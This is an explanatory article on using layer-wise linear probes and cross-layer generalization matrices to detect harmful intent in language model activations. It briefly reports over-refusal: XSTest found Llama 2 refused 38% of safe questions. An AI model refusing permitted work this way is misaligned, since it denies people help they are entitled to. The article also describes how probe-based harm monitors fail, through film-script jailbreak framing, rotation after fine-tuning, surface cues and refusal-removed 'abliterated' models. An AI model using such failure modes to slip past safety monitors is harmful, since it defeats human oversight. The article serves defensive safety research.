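# When a language model's representation of harmful intent becomes decodable and stable across its layers

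## Layers, probes and what it means to decode harmful intent

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Before the model produces the first word of its reply, the request passes through a stack of processing blocks called layers. Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B has 36. Each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier to tell from these activations whether the request was harmful, and it often succeeds using activations from well before the last layer.

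The questions "How do I kill a Python process?" (a running computer program) and "How do I kill a person?" share most of their words, but only the second is a request for something dangerous. In a model's lowest layers, the activations represent little more than the identity of each word. Somewhere in the higher layers, they begin to reflect the difference in danger. Researchers want to know at which layer this happens, whether the same internal pattern persists through the layers above, and whether it survives further training of the model or a disguised version of the request. This matters because some defences read or alter activations at one chosen layer, and they can miss harmful requests if the pattern has changed form by that layer.

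### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Llama-3.2-1B), and every layer then adds something to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

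$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector from the layer below. $\mathrm{Attn}$ is attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention's output is added. $\mathrm{MLP}$ is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The running total $h_\ell$ is the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, the stream at layer 20 equals the original token vectors plus everything the first 20 layers have added. Something layer 5 wrote can therefore still be present at layer 25, though a later layer can add a vector that cancels it.

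A forward pass is one run of a text through all the layers, from first to last. Each vector in it is identified by its layer (depth) and its token (position). A signal that grows as the model writes more of its answer is changing with position, not depth. In chat models a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so in the question about the Python process the vector at "kill" cannot contain anything about "Python". Many experiments read the activations at the last token because it can draw on the whole request.

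### Training a probe at each layer

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a property of the input from activations. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, trained probes for harm on 12 small open models, and the simplest version needs only averages. Run 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts through the model and record one vector per prompt at layer $\ell$. Average the harmful vectors to get $\mu_\ell^{+}$, average the harmless ones to get $\mu_\ell^{-}$, and subtract:

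$$w_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-}}{\lVert \mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-} \rVert}$$

The result is the mean-difference direction $w_\ell$, a vector of length one that points from the average harmless prompt towards the average harmful prompt. A new prompt's score is the dot product $h_\ell \cdot w_\ell$, which measures how far its vector $h_\ell$ lies along that direction. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives each layer its own direction.

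The main alternative is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels of the training examples as closely as possible. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, trained such a probe at every layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, so that the remaining weights show which components of the vector the predictions depend on. They averaged the vectors of all tokens, whereas Llorente-Saguer's main experiments used each component's largest value across the tokens.

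Whatever the method, a probe's score is informative only on prompts that played no part in its training. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 200 points perfectly, even if the labels are random. The source of the test prompts also matters. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 categories of harm on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes on the residual stream averaged 89% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data and 60% on prompts from two unfamiliar datasets, one of harmful requests and one of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on the familiar sources was high at nearly every layer, while accuracy on the unfamiliar harmful requests was low and peaked in the lower-middle layers. The depth at which harm becomes decodable therefore depends partly on how hard the test is.

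### AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR

Two measures summarise how well a probe's scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. One is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose four harmful prompts score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five harmless ones score 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The harmful prompt scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

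A working filter also needs a threshold, and when nearly all requests are harmless, even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. In the example, a threshold just above 5 flags no harmless prompt and catches three of the four harmful ones. If the harmless prompt that scored 5 had scored 8 instead, AUROC would fall only from 0.90 to 0.80, but the threshold would have to sit above 8 to flag no harmless prompt, and it would catch only one of the four harmful ones. For larger samples, researchers report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR). With 1,000 harmless prompts, they set the threshold so that ten score above it, then measure the share of harmful prompts it catches.

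AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR can differ widely in practice. On Llorente-Saguer's test prompts, ShieldGemma, a dedicated 9-billion-parameter safety classifier, reached an AUROC of 0.939 but a TPR at 1% FPR of only 0.304. Mean-difference probes averaged 0.975 and 0.706 on the same measures across the 12 models. Directions that Llorente-Saguer tuned to maximise a smooth version of AUROC averaged 0.982 and 0.797, a gain of only 0.007 in AUROC but 0.09 in TPR. AUROC can therefore look flat across layers while the detection rate that a real filter would achieve rises and falls.

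### What the labels record

A probe learns whatever its labels record, and "harmful intent" can refer to four properties that don't always occur together: whether the prompt asks for something harmful, whether its author intends harm, whether the model refuses, and whether a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's safety training) succeeds. For example, a crime novelist and a poisoner can send the same sentence, so a harmful prompt does not prove that its author intends harm.

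Whether a prompt is harmful also doesn't determine whether a model refuses it. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and found that Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of them. Conversely, in *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts already registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal.

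Four datasets supply many of the prompts in this field, and they record different things.

| Dataset | Is the prompt harmful? | Does the user intend harm? | Does the model refuse? | Does a jailbreak succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Yes, for every prompt | Not recorded | Not recorded | Researchers judge it from each model's response |
| Alpaca | No label; researchers assume harmless | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not applicable |
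| XSTest | 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts | Not recorded | Hand labels for the models tested | Not applicable |
| WildGuardMix | Labelled | Not recorded | Labelled for a stored reply | Only indirectly, through a label for harmful replies |

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, and counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry one out. Without an attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the instructions and Claude 2 with none, so harm and refusal almost coincide on AdvBench in such models. A probe that separates AdvBench prompts from those in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, could be detecting the harmful request, the coming refusal, or a difference in style between the two collections.

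Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, made it possible to separate some of these. Their WildGuardMix dataset has about 92,000 examples, including harmful and harmless requests in both direct and jailbreak-style form, with separate labels for prompt harmfulness, reply harmfulness and refusal. For much of the data, the researchers instructed various models either to refuse or to comply, so the refusal label describes the reply in the dataset, not what the model under study would do. The labels are also less reliable than a 0.98 AUROC might suggest. Annotators of the test set reached a Fleiss's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of 0.72 on whether a reply was a refusal, but only 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful.

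The table has no column for what the user wanted. The closest experiment concerns a harmless kind of intent. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote pairs of messages that ended identically ("Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now.") but had different openings, which showed whether the sender hoped for appreciation or criticism. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B, tested on wordings absent from its training data, identified the sender's wish with 74% accuracy at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. A classifier based only on which words occurred scored 48%, no better than chance.

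That rise with depth fits earlier work on BERT, an early language model. Tenney and colleagues (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found that probes read syntax best in BERT's lower layers and meaning best in its higher ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) extends the idea to harm, which it describes as a signal that emerges progressively with depth. Later evidence places meaning closer to the middle layers. Rogers and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, pointed out that in one BERT study only one semantic task scored best at the last layer, while three others peaked around the middle. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found meaning clearest in the central layers of the much larger DeepSeek-V3, with syntax salient over a wider range. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) still finds signs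 in the geometry of the layers that syntax comes before meaning. If harmful intent behaves like other kinds of meaning, the middle layers are a better place to look for it first than the last ones.

### Decodable and used

A successful probe shows that a property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can extract it from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues explain that a layer can carry leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) examined 32 open models and found that how well probes could extract syntax did not predict how well the models handled syntax in targeted tests.

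To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers subtract each vector's component along the probe's direction, or add more of that direction, and check whether the output changes. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a small model that performed below chance on a task about names, in which one direction encoded whether a name had already appeared. If this direction had caused the errors, removing it should have helped, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.0% as the researchers subtracted more of it. When removing a direction doesn't change the output, the model may still be using the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

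The best layer for reading a property may not be the best layer for changing behaviour. Kwon's probe performed best at layer 24, but adding the mean-difference direction there did not produce the intended replies. Adding a direction from logistic regression at layer 30 raised the share of replies that respected a wish for appreciation from 65% to 98%. Kwon changed both the layer and the type of direction, so the experiment does not show which change mattered.

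Probes can also find different directions for harmful intent at the same layer. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to activations at the last token and another to the largest activation values across all tokens. The two were about 73° apart on average at the same layer, yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.9 when applied to the other's activations. Any "harm direction" therefore depends on the layer, how the tokens are read and the training prompts.

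### Four senses of "stable"

A direction is stable across training samples if different prompts of the same kind yield nearly the same direction at the same layer. The detection performance of Llorente-Saguer's mean-difference probes levelled off at 50 examples per class, but this doesn't by itself show that the direction is stable, because two quite different directions can score equally well. Testing stability also requires measuring the angle between them.

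A direction is stable after fine-tuning if it still works once the model has been trained further. In Google's Gemma-3-1B, the direction rotated by 73° between the base model and the chat assistant trained from it. Harm was still decodable in the chat assistant, where a newly fitted direction caught 75.1% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, but the old direction caught only 17.5%.

A signal may also hold for plain requests but fail for reworded or adversarial ones. *Truth Lies Deep* (2026) reports an example from Microsoft's Phi-3. When a harmful request was framed as part of a film script, the estimated probability of harm was above 60% up to layer 10, collapsed between layers 10 and 12, and was near zero at the output.

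Stability across depth means that a probe trained at one layer still works at other layers without retraining. To establish it, researchers have to test each layer's probe on all the others, which produces a table of scores called a cross-layer matrix. High scores from probes trained separately at each layer do not establish stability, because each probe can rely on a different direction.

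## How a method from brain research tests whether a representation lasts

The cross-layer matrix comes from neuroscience. Suppose a classifier can detect from a brain recording whether a sound was a surprise, at any moment in the half second after it. One pattern of activity may have lasted the whole time, or several patterns may have followed one another, each enough to identify a surprise. Neuroscientists developed a method to distinguish these cases, and it also works for language models, with layers in place of moments.

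### One classifier per moment

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces around the head. At each instant the recording is a vector with one number per sensor, much like a token's vector at one layer of a model. In time-resolved decoding, researchers train a separate classifier at each instant to distinguish two conditions, then plot its score on held-out trials. The curve shows when the two conditions can be told apart from the recording. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes a reaction-time task in which such classifiers decoded, in order, the stimulus's location, the required response, the person's actual response, and whether the person's brain had registered an error.

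The curve alone can't show whether the underlying pattern stays the same. King and Dehaene test this with temporal generalization. They train a classifier at time $t$ and apply it, without retraining, to recordings from every other time $t'$. If it still separates the conditions, the pattern it relies on is present at both times. The results form a square matrix with a row for each training time and a column for each testing time. The diagonal, where the two times are equal, is the ordinary decoding curve, and the other cells show how long each pattern lasts.

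King and Dehaene prefer AUROC to accuracy for these cells. A classifier tested at a time other than its training time may put every trial in the same class. Its accuracy then falls to 50%, even if it still scores trials from one condition consistently higher than trials from the other.

### Four patterns in the matrix

King and Dehaene simulated signals with known behaviour over time to see what pattern each kind of brain activity produces in the matrix. Four of these patterns are useful for interpreting language models.

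| Shape | Scores away from the training time | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow diagonal | High only at neighbouring times | A chain of short-lived patterns |
| Square block | High throughout a period | One pattern that persists |
| Return after a gap | Fall to chance, then rise again | A pattern that disappears and comes back |
| Below chance | Under 0.5 | A pattern that reverses, so the classifier ranks the conditions the wrong way round |

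On the diagonal, the simulated chain, the persistent pattern and the returning pattern looked the same. Only the rest of the matrix separated them.

Real recordings often mix these shapes. Hebart, Bankson and colleagues (2018), in *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, gave 17 people a cue for one of four tasks, such as judging an object's colour or its size, and showed them the object two seconds later. Classifiers for the task produced one block before the object appeared and another afterwards, with little transfer between the two. But classifiers trained on the last half-second before the object appeared kept working for most of the time it was on the screen. *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* shows a return after a gap. Decoding of viewed objects peaked at about 120 and 200 milliseconds, and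 classifiers did not transfer between the peaks. There was some transfer, however, from the first peak to the period between 350 and 500 milliseconds.

The matrix may be asymmetric even if the direction that represents harm never changes. In King and Dehaene's simulations, a classifier trained on a clear signal and tested on a noisy one did better than a classifier trained on the noisy signal and tested on the clear one. If harm is clearer in a model's later layers, late probes may therefore do better on early layers than early probes do on late ones.

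*Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* (Rogers, Cox and colleagues, 2021) examines how a neural pattern can change while the information it carries stays available. The researchers recorded from electrodes on the brain surface of eight patients who were naming drawings. Classifiers could tell animate things from inanimate ones at every point from about 200 milliseconds onwards, but early classifiers worked only at nearby times, while later ones worked over a wider period. A simulated neural network gave the same result. Its activity followed a curved path, so the boundary between the two categories rotated, which may also explain the brain recordings. When the researchers simulated activity that moved in a straight line towards its final state, early classifiers continued to work. By the same reasoning, probes trained on early layers should keep working in later ones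 if a harm signal only grows stronger with depth, but not if it rotates.

### Two kinds of surprise in the brain

*Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds* (King, Gramfort and colleagues, 2014) reports both a diagonal and a square pattern in the same nine people. The volunteers listened to sequences of five sounds while 306 MEG sensors recorded their brain activity. In some sequences all five sounds were identical, and in others the fifth was different. One of these two sequences made up 80% of the trials in each block. A fifth sound that differed from the previous four was a local surprise, and the rarer sequence in a block was a global surprise. In a block where most sequences ended with a different sound, five identical sounds were the global surprise, so the researchers could separate the two effects using the same sounds.

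Both kinds of surprise were decodable for hundreds of milliseconds, with similar scores. AUROC for local surprise peaked at 0.70 about 120 milliseconds after the fifth sound, and for global surprise it was 0.66 at 350 milliseconds. Local surprise was decodable for about 400 milliseconds in total, but each classifier worked for only about 100 milliseconds, which produced a diagonal in its matrix. King and colleagues concluded that the signal passed through a series of brain areas. Global surprise produced a nearly square block that lasted until the recording ended at 700 milliseconds, as if one network had held the information in a stable form.

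The local matrix also showed a reversal, in which a classifier trained at 114 milliseconds had an AUROC of 0.71 at that time but 0.34 at 200 milliseconds, so it tended to rank surprising sounds below ordinary ones at the later time. If the pattern had simply changed sign, the later score would have been about 0.29, and the diagonal would have dropped to chance halfway through the change. The diagonal stayed above chance throughout, so King and colleagues concluded that the pattern had only partly reversed and that a new one had also appeared. They could not tell whether the first brain area had become inhibited or electrical currents in the cortex had changed direction.

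### Replacing moments with layers

For a language model, the procedure has five steps.

1. Run every prompt through the model and save its vector at each layer, always reading the tokens in the same way (for example, from the last token).
2. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set, and keep the same division at every layer.
3. Train one probe per layer on the training prompts.
4. Apply each probe, without retraining, to the test prompts' vectors at every layer, and record the AUROC.
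5. Repeat with other divisions of the prompts and average the results.

In Llama-3.2-1B, testing each of the 16 probes at all 16 layers gives a matrix of 256 scores. A harm direction that forms at layer 8 and then persists would produce a square block of high scores from layer 8 upwards. A direction that rotates steadily from layer to layer would produce a narrow diagonal of high scores, even if every probe scored 0.99 at its own layer. Researchers can use the same procedure for any label, including whether a jailbreak succeeds.

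The second step is needed because details peculiar to one prompt can persist in the residual stream from layer 5 to layer 12. Testing the layer 5 probe at layer 12 on a prompt that helped train it is therefore not a fair test. King and colleagues had the same problem with noise that persisted between neighbouring moments, so they never tested a classifier, at any time point, on the trials that had trained it.

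### Cluster-based permutation tests

A 32-layer model gives a matrix of 1,024 cells. If researchers tested each cell separately at the 5% level, about 51 would pass by chance even if no probe detected anything. Real effects usually extend over neighbouring cells, and a cluster-based permutation test uses this pattern.

*The Cluster Depth Tests* (Frossard and Renaud, 2021) describes the standard version of the method. Researchers compute a statistic for each cell, keep the cells above a chosen threshold and join adjacent ones into clusters. The sum of the statistics in a cluster is its mass. For example, if one row of the matrix has values of 0.5, 2.4, 3.1, 2.8 and 0.9 at layers 10 to 14, and the threshold is 2, then layers 11 to 13 form a cluster with a mass of 8.3.

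Researchers next estimate how large a cluster chance alone can produce. If a probe performed at chance, its AUROC would be as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it. Researchers can therefore randomly flip the signs of the deviations from 0.5, recompute the clusters and record the largest mass. *Sensory modality- and load-dependent changes across cortical working memory representations* repeated this 1,000 times for a matrix of brain data. If 12 of 1,000 random versions contained a cluster with a mass of at least 8.3, the p-value would be about 0.01.

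A significant cluster shows only that there is a real effect somewhere inside it. A cell with no effect that sits next to a real effect has roughly a 5% chance of passing the usual threshold and joining the cluster. Frossard and Renaud therefore warn against treating the first point of a cluster as the first time the conditions differ. Sassenhagen and Draschkow, in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data*, make the same objection to claims about when an effect starts or ends. In a language model, the lowest layer in a significant cluster is therefore not necessarily where the effect starts. Frossard and Renaud's own test does allow claims about individual points, because it compares each point with what chance produces at the same position within a cluster.

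The test also needs repeated measurements. Brain studies usually get these from different people, whereas a single model gives only one matrix. Researchers can repeat the analysis on different splits of the prompts, but in ten-fold cross-validation any two training sets share eight-ninths of their prompts. These repetitions are far less independent than measurements from different people, and a small p-value doesn't show that another model would behave the same way.

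### How rotation affects AUROC

A simple calculation shows what we can learn about a direction from the scores in the matrix. Suppose that at the test layer, the vectors for harmful and harmless prompts form two clouds whose centres are $d$ apart. Within each cloud, the vectors are normally distributed around the centre with standard deviation 1 in every direction. A probe from another layer has a unit direction $w$, at an angle $\theta$ to the line between the centres.

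The probe's score depends only on positions along $w$, and along that direction the two centres are $d\cos\theta$ apart. Now subtract the score of a random harmless prompt from that of a random harmful one. The difference has a mean of $d\cos\theta$ and a variance of 2, because each score contributes a variance of 1. AUROC is the chance that the difference is positive:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

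where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The table gives the results for two separations. Its last column assumes that researchers set a new threshold at the test layer, so that exactly 1% of harmless prompts pass it.

| Angle | AUROC, $d = 2$ | AUROC, $d = 4$ | TPR at 1% FPR, $d = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
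| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 180° | 0.08 | 0.002 | Near 0 |

At 90° the old probe performs at chance, but a new probe trained at that layer would decode harm as well as before, reaching 0.92 when $d = 2$. A probe's failure to transfer is therefore not evidence that the information is gone.

Successful transfer doesn't show that the direction is unchanged either. When the clouds are 4 standard deviations apart, a probe that is 60° off still has an AUROC of 0.92, but it detects only 37% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 95% for an aligned probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies the same geometry to two models at the same layer, where movement at right angles to a probe doesn't change its score.

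Researchers can't calculate the angle between classifiers from AUROC alone, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Desbordes, Olasagasti and colleagues (2026) used simulations in *Temporal evolution of Neural Codes* to show that different kinds of change in the brain can produce the same matrix. They propose measuring the angle as well.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports both measurements for probes that predict a language model's preferences. Probe directions from layers 2 to 17 were almost at right angles to those from layers 29 to 59, and probes transferred poorly between the early and late layers. The late directions had cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, so some may have been as much as 60° apart. Even so, a probe trained at any layer from 26 upwards predicted well at the other layers in that range.

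### Word order in a Greek language model

*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) used a cross-layer matrix to study how a model represents word order. Greek word endings show who is doing what, so speakers can reorder words without changing the meaning. In the Greek for "The teacher that the student likes is leaving", "likes" can come after "the student", which is the usual or canonical order, or before it. The researchers generated 128 such sentences from templates, in pairs that differed only in this order, and ran them through Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek-English model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

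At each layer, they reduced the activations for the words after "that" to four numbers: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the values are) and the kurtosis (how common extreme values are). They then trained logistic regression on these numbers to tell the two word orders apart. As a check, they ran the same analysis on the words up to and including "that", which are identical in both versions, and the scores were at chance in every layer. For the words after "that", scores were above chance from the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards chance in the last ones.

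In the matrix, a probe trained at one layer between about 5 and 19 worked at many others in that range. Zacharopoulos and colleagues also trained a single probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on each earlier layer. In a run of early layers, its AUROC was significantly below 0.5, and it classified 99.3% of the non-canonical sentences as canonical. The weights of probes trained at individual layers changed sign around layer 22. The researchers concluded that late layers recode information about word order towards the canonical form, rather than only losing it.

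The 99.3% figure is weaker evidence of a reversal than it first appears, because the same probe also classified 98.0% of the canonical sentences as canonical, giving it an overall accuracy of 49.3%. If the probe's direction had simply reversed, it would have labelled canonical sentences non-canonical. Instead, it labelled almost every sentence canonical, which can happen if the scores have shifted relative to the threshold. The below-chance AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The sign change also supports a reversal, although it involves only four weights per probe. Both results recurred with 1,024 sentences and in two variants of the model.

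The four summary numbers also limit the conclusion, because two vectors can point in unrelated directions and still have the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. The block from layer 5 to layer 19 therefore shows that these numbers relate to word order in a similar way across those layers, but not that one direction in the residual stream persists.

The study also covers only one construction in one language. In that construction, the canonical order always puts the subject before the verb, so the probe may have learned to detect either canonical order or subject-before-verb order. Zacharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not alter the late layers' activations to see what would change.

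*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable failure in the opposite direction, from early layers to late ones. When a model missed a contradiction between two statements, its late activations had moved close to those for statements that follow from one another. A nonlinear probe trained on early layers was wrong on 83% of late-layer cases, and a linear probe did about as badly. An overall shift in the activations could have contributed, according to the paper.

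### A puzzle and a number

Two other studies found representations that persist through most of a model but begin at different depths. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to solve Sudoku. A Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and each must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. The researchers trained 243 probes at each layer, one for each combination of a digit and a row, column or box, to predict whether the digit was already there.

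Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while those from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly at one another's layers. The model also used the directions these probes found. When Kniazev and Fijalkow edited them to indicate that a digit was already present in a cell's row, column and box, the model's preferred move changed in at least 95% of cases at every layer they tested. The edit affected the original move's score most at layer 4.

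The scoring rule probably made the transition look sharper than it was. Kniazev and Fijalkow counted a prediction as correct only if the probes were right about a digit in all 27 rows, columns and boxes. If errors were independent, raising each probe's accuracy from 95% to 99.9% would raise the share of predictions counted as correct from 25% to 97%.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found a stable representation that begins much earlier. They trained probes to identify which number a token stood for, using numbers in ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on one layer worked well on both near and distant layers, except for the first and the last. They also trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the remaining layer. In six models,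 accuracy was close to 100% at every intermediate layer.

The leave-one-out result is weaker evidence of stability than the matrix. A probe trained on many layers can find a compromise that works at all of them, even if each layer's best probe is different. The probes in the matrix were each trained on only one layer, so they couldn't find such a compromise.

The two studies' results may differ because a number is already in the input, so the model only has to preserve it. In Sudoku, the model must first combine many clues to work out which digits a row contains. Harm usually depends on how several words combine, as in "kill a process" and "kill a person", so its matrix might look more like the Sudoku matrix than the number matrix.

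### Where layers differ from moments

A forward pass, like a brain recording, is an ordered series of states in which each state depends on earlier ones, so the method can be applied to it with the same formulas for the scores. How to interpret the matrix is less certain, because a layer is not simply a later moment in the same system.

King and colleagues measured brain activity about every 4 milliseconds, which let them follow gradual change. A 16-layer model has only 16 discrete steps, and a single layer can change the vector considerably. An abrupt edge in the matrix may therefore mean only that there was nothing to measure between two layers.

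MEG sensors also stay in place, so the same pattern across them at two times suggests activity in the same brain areas. But each layer of a model has its own weights, and a direction need not mean the same thing at layer 5 and layer 25. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) treats it as normal for directions to rotate with depth. In models with 28 to 34 layers, directions related to risk-taking rotated from layer to layer, while the relationships between directions at the same layer stayed much the same. One direction was unusually steady, with a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 between layers 14 to 16 apart, which is still a rotation of 60° to 66°. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) follows a concept's direction through all the layers, on the grounds that a probe from one layer captures only part of its path.

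The residual stream creates the opposite problem because it makes some persistence automatic. King and colleagues interpreted their square block as brain activity that continued for hundreds of milliseconds. In a model, a square block may instead reflect information that remains in the residual stream but that no later layer uses. Štefánik and colleagues attribute the consistency of the number representations they studied mainly to the residual stream, though they add that a model need not preserve the structure they found.

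Activations also tend to grow with depth as each layer adds to the residual stream, so a threshold set at one layer can fail at a later one. Suppose harmless prompts average a score of 2 and harmful ones 6 at the layer where a probe was trained, and the threshold is 4. If every vector is three times as large at a later layer, the averages become 6 and 18, and the probe flags most harmless prompts. Its AUROC does not change, because multiplying every score by three preserves their order.

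Kniazev and Fijalkow observed a similar effect as their model filled in a Sudoku grid. They had set the probes' thresholds on the starting grids, where many digits were still missing. As the grid filled up, the probes' exact-match accuracy fell towards zero, while AUROC stayed at about 1.0 for layers 4 to 7. They compared positions in the text rather than layers, but a threshold can fail in the same way across layers. A cross-layer matrix of accuracies may therefore show a break where the direction has not changed, and a filter that reuses a probe at another layer needs a new threshold there.

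## Why a high probe score in early layers may not show that intent is represented

The diagonal of a cross-layer matrix shows the layers at which a probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but not which difference between the prompts the probe relies on. If the harmful prompts are also longer, or contain the word "bomb" more often, a probe may succeed in the first layer, before the model has combined the words into a request. The layer at which harm first seems decodable would then depend on how the researchers collected their prompts.

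In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared probes from the first, middle and last layers of three chat models. They trained each probe on harmful questions from one dataset and everyday instructions from Alpaca. On unseen prompts from the same two sources, first-layer probes were 94% to 98% accurate, close to the 99% or more for later-layer probes. On AdvBench, first-layer probes classified only 23% to 33% of the prompts as harmful, and middle- and last-layer probes classified 32% to 46% as harmful. These figures are low partly because the probes kept the classification threshold set during training.

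In a second, more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Last-layer probes trained on the original prompts recognised only 8% to 37% of the rewritten ones as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes recognised 83% to 100% as harmless in the cases they tested, so they had relied heavily on how the requests were phrased. When asked outright whether a prompt was safe, the models themselves classified at least 96% correctly on every dataset tested. The probes' training data included no harmless prompts in the style of the harmful ones, so nothing in training discouraged the probes from using style.

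### Full stops in AdvBench

Llorente-Saguer tried to remove such cues before training any probes. The 12 models had 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters and came from four families. Each family included a base model, a chat model and an "abliterated" model, which is a chat model with its weights edited to remove the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts and chose the layer using another 50 of each. The final test added harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and safe prompts from XSTest, none of which were used for fitting.

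The tuned directions, with their mean AUROC of 0.982 and TPR at 1% FPR of 0.797, performed best. AUROC changes in jumps, as one pair of prompts after another swaps order, so an algorithm can't improve it by small steps. Llorente-Saguer therefore maximised a smooth substitute:

$$\hat{U}(w) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i,j}\sigma\big(w \cdot (x_i - x_j)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of a harmful prompt, $x_j$ is the vector of a harmless one, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the harmful prompt's score goes from far below the harmless one's to far above it.

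Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, while only about 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts ended in any punctuation. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99, higher than the tuned directions later achieved. Llorente-Saguer therefore deleted final punctuation from all prompts. Otherwise, a probe on the last token could have separated the two datasets from the first layer onwards, because the full stop is already in the input.

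*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), an earlier paper, may show what happens when punctuation is not removed. Llorente-Saguer read the last token of AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, described no removal of punctuation, and measured each prompt's angle to a reference direction. Harmful prompts clustered tightly, with a standard deviation of 2° to 3°, compared with 10° to 16° for harmless ones. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the score based on this angle separated AdvBench from XSTest perfectly at every layer. Llorente-Saguer thought the tight cluster was most likely due to AdvBench's uniform phrasing. Identical full stops would also produce a tight cluster, and they would explain a perfect score in the lowest layers.

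Deleting punctuation removes only one cue. In the later study, harmful prompts were easier to separate from XSTest's safe prompts than from Alpaca's, even though XSTest's resemble dangerous ones. With HarmBench as the harmful set, mean AUROC was 0.979 against XSTest and 0.961 against Alpaca, and the other two harmful sets gave the same order. One possible reason is that XSTest is mostly questions, while AdvBench and HarmBench are mostly commands. Even a random direction reached an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.74, depending on the model. Llorente-Saguer's baselines did not include a classifier based on words alone, so it is unclear how much of the 0.982 score could be explained by vocabulary.

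### Four ways to read a prompt

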